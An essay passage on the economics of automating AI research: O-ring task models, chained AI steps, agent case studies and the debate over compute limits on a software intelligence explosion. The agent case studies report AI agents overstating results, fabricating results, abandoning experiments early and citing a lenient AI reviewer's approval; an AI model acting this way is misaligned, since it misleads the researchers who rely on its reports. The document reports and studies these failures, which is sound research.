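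### What people do with the time they save

Kremer's formula says nothing about what happens to a worker's time when a machine takes over a step. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a worker with a fixed amount of time to divide among the tasks. A machine does its tasks at a given quality, and the worker spreads the same time over fewer tasks and does them better. They call this the "focus" mechanism. If the machine does k of the n tasks at quality m, output is

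Y = mᵏ · q(t₁) · … · q(tₙ₋ₖ), with t₁ + … + tₙ₋ₖ = T

where T is the worker's total time and q(t) is the quality that t hours produce.

Suppose a researcher has 80 hours for a project with four steps: design, coding, running the experiment and interpretation. Suppose also that every 10 hours spent on a step halves the chance of a fatal mistake in it, so a step's quality after t hours is q(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/10). With 20 hours on each step, each has quality 0.75 and the project is worth 0.32. AI then takes over coding and running the experiment. The researcher can either keep spending 20 hours on each remaining step and take the other 40 hours off, or spend 40 hours on each, which raises the quality of each to 0.94.

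| Quality of AI at coding and running | Project value if the researcher takes the time off | Project value if the researcher reallocates the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

When AI is as good as the researcher, at 0.75, all of the improvement comes from reallocating the researcher's time. Worse AI, at 0.6, does no harm if the researcher uses the freed time well. Even with perfect AI, the project only reaches 0.88, because design and interpretation can still go wrong.

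The first of three results Gans and Goldfarb draw from their model is that judging automation task by task is incomplete, because automating one task changes the return to automating others. In the example, handing only the coding to AI of quality 0.6 raises the project's value from 0.32 to 0.36. Handing over the running as well lowers it back to 0.32, because the researcher gains less from the additional time. They use this result to criticize indices that estimate an occupation's exposure to AI by adding up its exposed tasks, which they expect to overstate job losses when tasks are complements.

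The second result is that companies may have to automate several tasks at once. Suppose two steps have quality 0.5 and the rest are perfect, so the project is worth 0.25. A machine could do either step perfectly for a fee of 0.3 per step. Automating one step raises the project's value to 0.5, a gain of 0.25, which is less than the fee. Automating both raises it to 1, a gain of 0.75 for a total fee of 0.6. If the machine improves gradually, the company doesn't use it until its quality reaches about 0.92, and then automates both steps together. Smooth progress in AI can therefore have no visible effect for a long time and then make the project's value jump.

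The third result is that labour income can rise under partial automation, because better work elsewhere makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. In the four-step example with AI at 0.9, a given improvement in the quality of interpretation is worth 1.8 times as much as before. But an extra hour of work is worth less than half as much, because 40 hours have already removed most of the mistakes. Whether labour income rises therefore depends on how much people can still improve the steps they keep. They can probably still improve them a lot when nobody knows how to approach the research question.

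Some field evidence supports the focus mechanism. In an experiment described in *Automation Enables Specialization*, supermarket cashiers who both scanned goods and collected payment took longer over payment when they scanned faster. Relieving them of one task raised their effort on the other. But a cashier's effort is very different from a scientist's judgement, and research steps may teach people things they need later. In the model in *Workflows and Automation*, which includes such learning between tasks, automating the first few tasks in a related group adds little or no output because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. Similarly, a researcher who never reads the code or the raw output may become worse at interpreting results, no matter how much time they have for it.

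### Handing AI several steps in a row

Checking takes time too, and a person who checks AI's work after every step may save little. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study when a company should let AI do several consecutive steps, a "chain", and have a person check only the final output. Their example is a data scientist who defines a question, lets AI fetch the data, analyse it and draft a report, and then reviews the report. If AI completes step i with probability qᵢ and failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds with the product of these probabilities. The person repeats the request until it works, so the expected time is

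t / (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ)

where t is the time needed to instruct the AI once and check what comes back.

So adding a step to a chain requires no extra checking but makes failure more likely. A company may therefore give AI a step that a person would do better in isolation, because giving it to a person would break the chain and create another checkpoint.

Their worked examples assume that a manual step takes 5 units of time and one AI attempt takes 1. At these times, the fastest way to complete ten equally difficult steps changes as follows.

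| AI's chance of success on each step | Cheapest arrangement | Expected human time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A person does everything | 50 |
| 0.5 | A person checks after every one or two steps | 20 |
| 0.8 | A person checks after every five steps | 6.1 |
| 0.9 | A person checks once, at the end | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | A person checks once, at the end | 1.1 |

Raising AI's success probability per step from 0.1 to 0.2 saves no time, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 more than halves the remaining time. The gains are uneven because the probabilities multiply across steps and because companies change how they arrange the work at particular thresholds. The position of the difficult steps also matters. If AI always succeeds at five of the ten steps and succeeds one time in ten at the others, the job takes 26 units of time when the easy steps come first, because AI can do them in one chain. It takes 30 when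 easy and hard steps alternate, because AI has to stop after each easy step.

Demirer and colleagues found matching patterns in occupational data, where steps done by AI tend to be next to one another. The evidence is indirect because a GPT model supplied the order of the steps. They also assume that a person can tell from the final output whether the chain succeeded. But in research, a coding mistake in the third step may not be visible in a well-written report.

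### Which step failed in automated research projects

An AI research project has roughly six steps: choosing a question, designing the experiments, writing code, running it, interpreting the results and reviewing the work. If a project's quality is the product of the quality of each step, AI that codes perfectly but designs experiments badly should produce bad papers. Two small studies followed AI agents, systems that plan and carry out long tasks with software tools, through whole projects and recorded where they failed.

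In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that were under submission to the AI conference NeurIPS and not yet public. One was whether changes to a language model's weights can be used to measure and control its personality traits. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They had six days and $3,000 of model use per paper, plus chips for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

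The engineering succeeded. The agents debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers without human help on any of these steps, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in endless errors. The graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

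The agents dropped promising hypotheses after weak tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic data. In the personality project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. In the detector project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, did not use the remaining 110 hours of its original schedule to try a new one, and then argued that no detector of the required kind could work. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later raised, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. Lack of resources does not explain this, since both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

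Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, used older models and had them do more of the research, including choosing the question. Agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas, planned experiments and evaluated the results, while Anthropic's Claude Code wrote and ran the programs. People helped choose which four ideas to pursue. Three of the projects failed. The fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

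| Project | What went wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits (Kirgis and colleagues) | Design: small datasets and traits chosen by hand | Rejected, 2 out of 6 |
| Accuracy detector (Kirgis and colleagues) | Design and interpretation: the agent generalised from a few failed tests | Rejected, 1 out of 6 |
| Cooperation with unfamiliar partners in a card game (Trehan and Chopra) | Code: the agent wrote a bare prototype and kept returning to an outdated library | Abandoned |
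| Planning with a learned simulator (Trehan and Chopra) | Code and design: the agent replaced the proposed method with a simpler one, and the test was too easy to separate it from the baseline | Abandoned |
| A new training signal for a learned simulator (Trehan and Chopra) | Design and code: the plan used fixed data for a method that must gather its own, and the program passed on rewards of zero | Abandoned |
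| Detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety rules (Trehan and Chopra) | Interpretation: the agent overlooked faulty outputs and overstated its results until people stepped in | Accepted |

The third abandoned project shows how one mistake spreads. With rewards of zero, part of the model had nothing to learn from, and the baseline performed 95 per cent below its established level. Any comparison with that baseline was meaningless, however well the agent did the later steps. Trehan and Chopra also found that the evaluating agent tended to miss failures because it read the reports written during the experiment instead of the raw logs, so a single check at the end of a long chain can miss earlier mistakes.

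*InnovatorBench* (2025), a benchmark of language-model research tasks, tested agents that were given the correct solution as a hint. Small errors in reimplementing that solution left them with worse results than the simpler method they had used without the hint.

The older agents often failed at coding, while the newer ones coded well but failed at design and judgement. The comparison is rough because the tasks, tools and standards differed, but it suggests that better coding alone was not enough to produce publishable research, as the O-ring formula predicts. Simply multiplying the qualities of each step is too strict, however, since the graders in Kirgis and colleagues' study found minor results of interest in both rejected papers.

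Six projects are too few to show how often agents fail. Kirgis and colleagues' graders knew that AI had written the papers, and the team discloses that some of its core members were already known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. The team reran the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw mostly the same failures, but could not test Anthropic's strongest model.

### Trying again until something works

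The strongest reply to the O-ring argument, for a laboratory with abundant AI labour, is that it can rerun a failed experiment or start a hundred projects at once, whereas a shuttle crew gets one launch. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A project with ten steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, succeeds about 60 per cent of the time, so five attempts give about a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. Even at p = 0.1, 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance.

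Being able to check each step helps even more. If each of ten steps has a 0.5 chance of success, the whole project succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. A laboratory that recognises each failure immediately and repeats only the failed step needs 20 steps of work on average to finish.

Both calculations assume that someone can recognise success. Suppose one attempt in ten is sound, and a reviewer accepts 90 per cent of sound papers and 10 per cent of unsound ones. Half of the accepted papers are then unsound, however many attempts are made. If the reviewer accepts only 1 per cent of unsound papers, 91 per cent of the accepted ones are sound. The quality of review therefore takes the place of the worst step in limiting the project.

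Some research tasks can be checked with a score. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which agents beat human experts at improving the training of small language models, where each attempt gets a score and the laboratory can keep the best attempt. They admit that nobody knows how much of the work at leading AI companies consists of improving such well-defined scores. If most of it does, poor judgement about open-ended questions would hold back progress much less than their two rejections suggest.

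Open-ended questions have no such score, and even expert reviewers are unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues note that when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. A developer who submits many AI-written papers and reports only the acceptances exploits this noise. AI reviewers might do better. In the shadow projects, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but both papers were bad, so nobody could tell whether it recognised quality or rejected everything. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

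Attempts by the same model are also unlikely to be independent. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) analysed 800 runs by eight combinations of model and software on 100 research tasks and found that all eight shared the core patterns of failure, although they differed widely in how often they fabricated results. An AI judge labelled the failures, and human experts checked its labels on only 50 runs. Running a model a hundred times won't help if it chooses the same inadequate data each time. Trehan and Chopra didn't run many attempts at each idea and keep the best, so their three failures don't show what a laboratory could achieve that way.

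A failed attempt is also more useful in research than in a shuttle launch, but only if the experiment was designed well enough to show why the attempt failed. The accepted paper in Trehan and Chopra's study began as a method that didn't work. An agent changed the question to why the method failed, and the answer became the paper's contribution. The detector project also ended in a negative result, but the grader rejected it because the tests were too narrow to support the conclusion.

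Retries also use more resources than the formula for chains suggests, because the formula counts only the person's time, and each new attempt at an experiment uses chips as well. When testing an idea requires a large training run, a laboratory can afford few attempts, however cheap its AI researchers are.

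## The case that compute limits AI research

Compute limits the testing of new ideas as well as repeat attempts at old ones. Researchers seldom know whether a change will help until they have trained a model with it. AI systems could write a thousand proposals overnight, but a fixed stock of chips can test only a limited number of them. Ideas also get harder to find, so each further gain takes more tests. On this argument, a burst of AI labour speeds up research for a while, and then progress slows down.

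### Why the burst would fade

*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 Epoch AI article by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, makes the best-known version of this argument. They accept that a software explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. But they think research also needs data from experiments, which extra thinking can only partly replace. In their view, an acceleration would last until compute became scarce, and AI companies would then need more chips. AI could speed up chip production too, but only once companies had deployed it throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably well beyond it.

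The article borrows an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, it claims, an explosion would fizzle out before software efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson of Forethought could not tell where the tenfold limit came from, but the law of motion for algorithmic efficiency gives a similar one. Suppose AI labour becomes unlimited and research effort jumps to its ceiling of about 5.7 times today's level. Progress speeds up at once, then slows as the easier ideas run out. It is back at its old pace when algorithmic efficiency has grown by a factor of

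5.7^r

where r is the returns to research. With r = 0.75 this factor is 3.7, and with r = 1.2 it is about 8. If r is 0.75 because λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.2, and efficiency was tripling each year beforehand, the burst lasts about nine months. After that, progress on the same chips is slower than it was before automation. The limit is sensitive to r, however. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, and at 1.9 the factor is 27.

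The evidence that thinking and experiments are complements is indirect. Among the software fields that Epoch AI has compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each increasing by a factor of three to four per year. That suggests experiments matter, but rising investment could have driven both trends. Erdil and Barnett add that programming libraries, and more recently AI coding tools, have automated much of the programming in research without any dramatic acceleration. They admit that this is evidence about how research tasks combine and has little direct bearing on experiments. They call their evidence low in quality and don't rule out an elasticity of 1 or more, but they would treat a software explosion as unlikely by default.

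### How companies divide their chips

OpenAI's budget shows how much it relies on experiments. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went to final training runs. The total comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5's final run from the cluster size, run length and chip prices, assuming 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. For the other models, it estimated the number of calculations in the final run and converted that into a cost.

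The 2026 estimates for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai rest on better spending data, because both had to publish accounts before listing their shares. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over a year and Z.ai spent $216 million. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits this expectation because it put the largest share into final runs, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also falls from nearly 23 per cent to about 12 if its video model, Hailuo, is excluded. Epoch AI infers from such figures that learning from the leaders does not remove the need to experiment.

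Heavy spending on experiments doesn't prove that they set a ceiling on progress, though. A company would also spend most of its budget on experiments if thinking and compute combined with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 and compute had a large weight. Budget shares are evidence about that weight, α, but they don't determine the substitution parameter ρ.

A company short of research chips could divert some from serving customers. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving its models, so even a complete switch would have raised research compute by only two thirds. Buying more chips adds more. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at roughly three times its 2025 budget. While companies keep buying at that rate, the limit that compute places on research rises every year, and the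 case that compute limits research applies only to an explosion in AI progress driven by software alone. Epoch AI doubts that such growth in compute can continue once the leading companies depend on the growth of world chip production, because the industry's capital spending is already near $1 trillion a year.

### Experiments close in size to the largest models

A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can still run more experiments as its algorithms improve, because doubling their efficiency lets it train twice as many models of a given capability. Defenders of the compute argument can answer that small models are the wrong thing to test. As Davidson puts their case, the experiments that count are near-frontier ones, which are close in size to the largest training runs. If each takes, say, 1 per cent of the laboratory's compute, the laboratory can never run more than 100 at once. More efficient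 algorithms don't raise that limit, because the laboratory uses them to train a better model with the same compute, and a near-frontier experiment takes as much compute as before.

Whether research needs experiments of this size is unsettled. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier runs. They note that small experiments may reveal little about what works at much larger scales, but that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and that more research could improve their methods.

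In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed 36 innovations behind two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the computation used in the experiments that the original paper described. Nine needed almost none, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and researchers could check them without a full training run. For the other 27, the computation used per innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year. Computation per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more on experiments.

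Many useful ideas needed little compute. Barnett calculates that about half of the 36 ideas he studied could have been developed even if researchers had been limited to the compute that trained GPT-2 in 2019, or to eight H100 chips. His totals leave out failed experiments and often miss later tests at full scale, so they understate the compute a company uses before it trusts an idea enough to put it in a frontier model. They also cover only published work on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

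### Advances that pay off at scale

The near-frontier argument is strongest if the most valuable ideas look useless in small models. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues looked for such ideas in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if its main benefit appears only with a lot of compute. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the compute the old method needs divided by the compute the new one needs for the same performance. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half the compute, and a gain below 1 means it needs more.

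They took estimates from published results, then trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

| Change | Estimate from published results | Measured gain, smaller model | Measured gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization, which keeps values inside the network in a stable range | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings, which encode the order of words | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
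| FlashAttention, which uses chip memory better | 1, but 2 to 4 times faster by the clock | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Sparse attention, which links each word to only some of the earlier ones | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | 1, but about 12 times faster at generating text | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Mixture of experts, which activates only part of the model for each word | 7 to 11 | not tested | not tested |
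| Transformer, the design behind current language models | 20 to 50 | not tested | not tested |

Henry Josephson, one of the team, argued in a 2025 guest article for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, that the biggest advances have needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and that they account for perhaps 99 per cent of the total gain. The speed of takeoff would then depend on how easily AI systems could find more such advances.

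The 99 per cent figure is hard to interpret because gains multiply. If every doubling counts equally, compute-dependent advances still account for a little under 90 per cent of the progress, using the middle of the ranges in the table. The experiments support the claim less well than the published results do. Neither of the compute-dependent changes tested beat the baseline. They were harmful in the smaller model and roughly neutral in the larger one, so the evidence for large gains comes entirely from other people's papers. The combined gain from the other changes also halved between the two model sizes, even though they were classed as scale-independent.

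Finding an idea may take less compute than getting its full benefit. Sanderson and colleagues note that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent ideas in small experiments. The transformer, the largest advance on Josephson's list, is a clear example. According to Barnett, its inventors trained every model in their 2017 paper on one machine with eight chips, and it beat the best translation systems of the time. Discovering it therefore didn't require a large laboratory, although only large laboratories could exploit it fully.

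Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied the same question more systematically in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), had estimated that better pre-training algorithms improved performance between 2014 and 2023 as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and measured how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than half. Together, the innovations cut compute by a factor of 7.9, including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, the leading earlier design for language. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Including published estimates for better data and other changes they didn't test, the total at small scale was about 76.

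To explain the rest, they compared the transformer and the LSTM at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8 times at low performance to 29 times at higher performance. Extending the trend to the compute of leading models in 2023 gives an advantage of 352 times. A better division of compute between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7, which also grows with scale. The remaining improvements help equally at all sizes and bring the total to about 3,360 times. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of that total, again counting every doubling equally.

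Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a long way, since the largest transformer they trained had 29 million parameters. Their answer also depends on the slope of the LSTM's trend, which few others have measured. Their total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and they leave out reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and feedback. Even so, they have direct evidence that the transformer's lead widens with size, and this has a large effect on any one laboratory. At small scale, algorithms improved at closer to the pace of chips.

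One argument is that limits on compute would obstruct both the discovery and the use of new algorithms, since a transformative idea may look modest in a small test. This matters less than it first appears for an intelligence explosion on existing hardware, because a fixed stock of chips can be very large. A company with hundreds of thousands of chips can test ideas at scales where the transformer's advantage is already obvious.

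### When algorithms wait for training compute

Training compute could also hold back progress even if experiments were free. An illustrative model shows the extreme case:

C = min(A, T) · T

Here C is the capability of the finished model, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is the compute used to train the model, with A and T in comparable units. When A is below T, the formula reduces to A · T, which matches the usual assumption that better algorithms work like extra compute. Once A is above T, it reduces to T², and further improvements in algorithms do not increase C.

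Suppose training compute, T, is 10. Raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 because the laboratory can't yet use the better algorithms. If the laboratory then doubles T to 20, capability quadruples to 400 because some of those algorithms become usable.

Such a limit could easily go unnoticed in past data. If A and T both triple every year from the same starting point, capability grows ninefold a year. Anyone who assumed C = A · T would credit half of that growth to algorithms and expect that half to continue if the company stopped buying chips. In the model with the limit, capability would instead stop growing immediately. AI researchers could keep improving the algorithms, but the improved algorithms would not produce a better AI researcher, so the feedback loop would break. Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage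 of training compute among the possible bottlenecks for this reason.

The model is too strict if taken literally. Gundlach and colleagues found gains of 7.9 times at a small, fixed scale, which shows that better algorithms can help without more compute. DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B with 2.8 million GPU-hours of training on H800 chips, compared with Llama's 30.8 million on the more powerful H100. The comparison is loose, since the two models were trained on different data and some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. Cunningham and colleagues also judge that the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability has stayed roughly constant. But training compute grew throughout the period they studied, so their finding can't show what would happen if compute stopped growing.

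### A decade of scarcer large experiments

Davidson has two replies to the near-frontier argument. First, researchers may be able to extrapolate from runs that use a smaller and smaller fraction of the company's compute. Second, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips over the past ten years, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than before. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it has.

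Published growth rates support the claim of scarcity. Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.1-fold annual growth in the compute behind notable models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite 3.3-fold annual growth in the total stock of chips. At those rates, the number of frontier-sized runs that the world's chips can support falls by about a fifth each year, and to roughly a ninth of its starting value in ten years. Barnett's data show a similar decline in the relative size of experiments. If the compute used in experiments behind successful ideas grows 2.53-fold a year while that of the largest runs grows 4.1-fold, then after five years the ratio of a typical experiment's size to a frontier run's is less than a tenth of what it was. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that experiments must keep pace with frontier runs.

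Josephson thinks the reply overlooks how much the meaning of "small" has changed. A test on a few hundred H100 chips is small beside a frontier run but enormous compared with those of a few years ago, and may be large enough to reveal which compute-dependent ideas will work. This replaces the strict near-frontier argument with a weaker one, that experiments must grow in absolute size. If the compute needed to test each new idea rose 2.53 times a year, a fixed stock of chips could test only about a hundredth as many ideas after five years. Barnett's figures don't establish that this growth was necessary, because researchers with more chips tend to run larger experiments whether or not they need them.

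Gundlach and colleagues' findings are a more serious problem for Davidson because they cast doubt on the evidence that progress did not slow. The transformer's advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run, so algorithms measured against the LSTM seem to improve every year that companies train larger models, even if nobody discovers anything. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models would show progress of about 63 per cent a year against the LSTM and none against an ordinary transformer. Discovery could therefore have slowed over the decade with little effect on the usual statistics.

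Davidson's argument also depends on what else changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If the extra researchers made up for the scarcity of large experiments, then thinking can partly replace such experiments, which supports Davidson. But the stock of chips they used also roughly tripled each year. The dispute is about what happens when research labour grows a thousandfold while the chips stay the same, and the past decade has no example of that.

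## The case that bottlenecks bind late or not at all

Davidson calls the compute limit the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, but he thinks the elasticity of 0.7 that Erdil and Barnett borrowed from manufacturing is too low for AI research. In his note for Forethought, he argues that compute would probably slow an explosion only in its late stages.

Economists' estimates of ρ reportedly run from −1.2 to −0.15. If compute and labour have equal weight, these values cap the pace of AI software progress at about 2 to 100 times today's.

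### Small changes and very large ones

Economists often estimate ρ in settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by a factor of thousands or millions, and Davidson points out that nobody has tested the CES formula over such a range.

The formula supports his caution. If labour doubles while compute stays fixed, output rises by 38 per cent at ρ = −0.4 and by 41 per cent at ρ = 0, which would be hard to tell apart in noisy data. Compute's share of costs would differ more clearly, rising from 50 to 57 per cent at ρ = −0.4 and staying at 50 per cent at ρ = 0. But data from a doubling of labour can't show whether ρ stays the same once labour is a million times more abundant.

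This is a reason to distrust the estimates, but not to think they are too low, because substitution could also get harder as labour increases, once researchers have found the easy ways to save on experiments. Davidson offers a thought experiment that favours easier substitution. With unlimited AI researchers, a laboratory could have them do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, replacing computation with thought entirely. He grants that this is infeasible. It also would not save computation on a fixed stock of chips, because AI researchers run on chips too, and a model uses far more computation to reason through a multiplication than the multiplication itself requires.

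### Smarter researchers as well as more of them

The economic estimates describe what happens when companies add workers. In an explosion, AI researchers would also become smarter and think faster, and Davidson expects compute to limit those gains less. He cites a small survey by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) in *Takeoff Forecast*, which they wrote to support *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast within a few years. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in their company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median of eight answers was 6.25, which Davidson rounds to 6. For "research taste" alone, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them, the median was 3.25.

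Eight friends are a small and unrepresentative sample. The question also starts from an imaginary company of median researchers, whereas real companies already employ their best people. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that raising today's staff to the level of the best would make research about 2.5 times faster. If they are right, ρ cannot be as low as −1, which would cap the speedup at 2 times, but it could still be −0.4, which would cap it at 5.7 times.

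A larger gain requires AI researchers to be better than the best people. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sign that skill levels off at the top of the human range, and they guess that AI could eventually choose experiments at least 1,000 times better than top researchers do. That extrapolates far beyond a factor of 3.25. Ho and Whitfill point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that there is little data on whether a researcher who is twice as smart is worth two researchers, more, or fewer.

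### How fast research could go on today's chips

Davidson also asks readers to imagine trillions of superintelligent researchers arriving at an AI company today. They could run smaller experiments, stop each one as soon as its result was clear, optimise every part of the software and invent better algorithms. He finds it implausible that this would make progress less than 10 times faster, so he rejects values of ρ below −0.3. He also doubts that the maximum speed-up is below 30 times, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.2. He thinks most of these savings have no counterpart in manufacturing, since a washing-machine factory, for example, can't replace its production line with a small-scale experiment.

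This reasoning infers ρ from a belief about speed, so it can't be more reliable than that belief. Davidson bases his belief on conversations with AI researchers and on thinking through what they could do with abundant labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland looked at a similar question, using three methods to estimate how much software progress would speed up if a company had an AI system that does the work of the best human researcher 30 times faster, with 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers.

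| Method | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Guess the gain from each improvement, such as early stopping or better taste, and multiply | 417 |
| Combine polls on compute and talent with guesses about the rest | 26 |
| Start from lab employees' direct estimates of a similar scenario, then adjust | 24 |

They rejected the first figure as too high and settled on 25. This is also a reason for caution about Davidson's method, since multiplying the savings from a list of plausible ways to save compute can give a total that the people who compiled the list don't believe.

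For the third method, five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 copies of every colleague, all working at 30 times human speed. On average, they expected AI progress to be about 5 times faster, with answers ranging from 1.5 to 20 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average because about half of progress comes from training compute, which the copies would not speed up. They then multiplied the result by 2.5 because the AI researchers would all match the best human.

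Without that last adjustment, the employees' average implies a software speedup of about 10. If 30 copies at 30 times the speed count as 900 times the labour, the CES formula gives a speedup of 10 at ρ = −0.2 and about 5 at ρ = −0.4. The average falls at the lower end of the range Davidson favours, but the individual answers span most of the disputed values. Davidson accepts that a sceptic could argue that the maximum speed is low. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

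### Several routes to better AI

In the CES formula, a negative ρ makes every input a potential bottleneck. Davidson suggests that there may be several routes to better AI, and that only one has to work. A company might extrapolate from small experiments, design much better ones, improve the programs around a finished model, or use its models to generate better training data. Each route would have its own ρ, and the company would move its researchers to the one that made best use of abundant labour.

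Suppose nine tenths of today's progress comes from large experiments with ρ = −0.4, and one tenth from a second route with ρ = 0. With 1,000 times the labour on each, the large experiments would produce progress at 4.4 times today's total pace, and the second route at 3.2 times. With a million times the labour on each, the figures would be 5 times and 100 times, so the second route would provide nearly all the progress.

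The illustration leaves out two difficulties. First, ideas on the minor route also get harder to find, and they would run out faster if all the researchers moved there. Gains from better programs around a fixed model may be large for a while and then stop. Second, the best route may need compute too. Testing a new program around a model requires running the model, generated data uses inference compute and then training compute, and the evidence on scale-dependent algorithms suggests that small experiments can miss the most valuable ideas.

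In their article for Forethought, Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI extrapolated some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. This shows that researchers can use small runs to forecast how a known method will perform at scale, but not that they can use them to identify which new method will perform best at scale. Eth and Davidson also suggest that AI researchers short of chips might abandon machine learning for systems designed explicitly, without training. That would avoid the compute limit if it worked, but nobody has built a competitive system this way.

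### Fizzle or explosion

Even if compute is only a weak limit, ideas still get harder to find. Eth and Davidson use a toy model to weigh this against the growth of AI labour. In it, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two researchers on the same chips.

| Papers needed for each doubling of efficiency | Months each doubling takes | Result |
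|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18, … | 2, 3, 4.5, … | Progress fizzles |
| 2, 4, 8, … | 2, 2, 2, … | Steady exponential growth |
| 2, 3, 4.5, … | 2, 1.5, 1.1, … | Progress becomes infinite after 8 months |

Progress accelerates if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before, meaning that the returns to research, r, are above 1. If the first doubling takes a month, five doublings take only about 300 days even at r = 0.7, and they make the software about 30 times better. At r = 3, they take about 73 days.

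To estimate r, Eth and Davidson used Epoch AI's studies of how software efficiency grew with the number of researchers. The central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They raised their estimate to between 1 and 4 because efficiency measures miss new capabilities and improvements made after training.

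Computing power grew throughout the period these studies cover, so some of the progress may have come from chips. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their range for r to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. They say the true fall could be larger, because each increase in computing power let researchers look for algorithms at a scale nobody had explored, where easy discoveries were still available. With a fixed stock of chips, those easy discoveries would run out.

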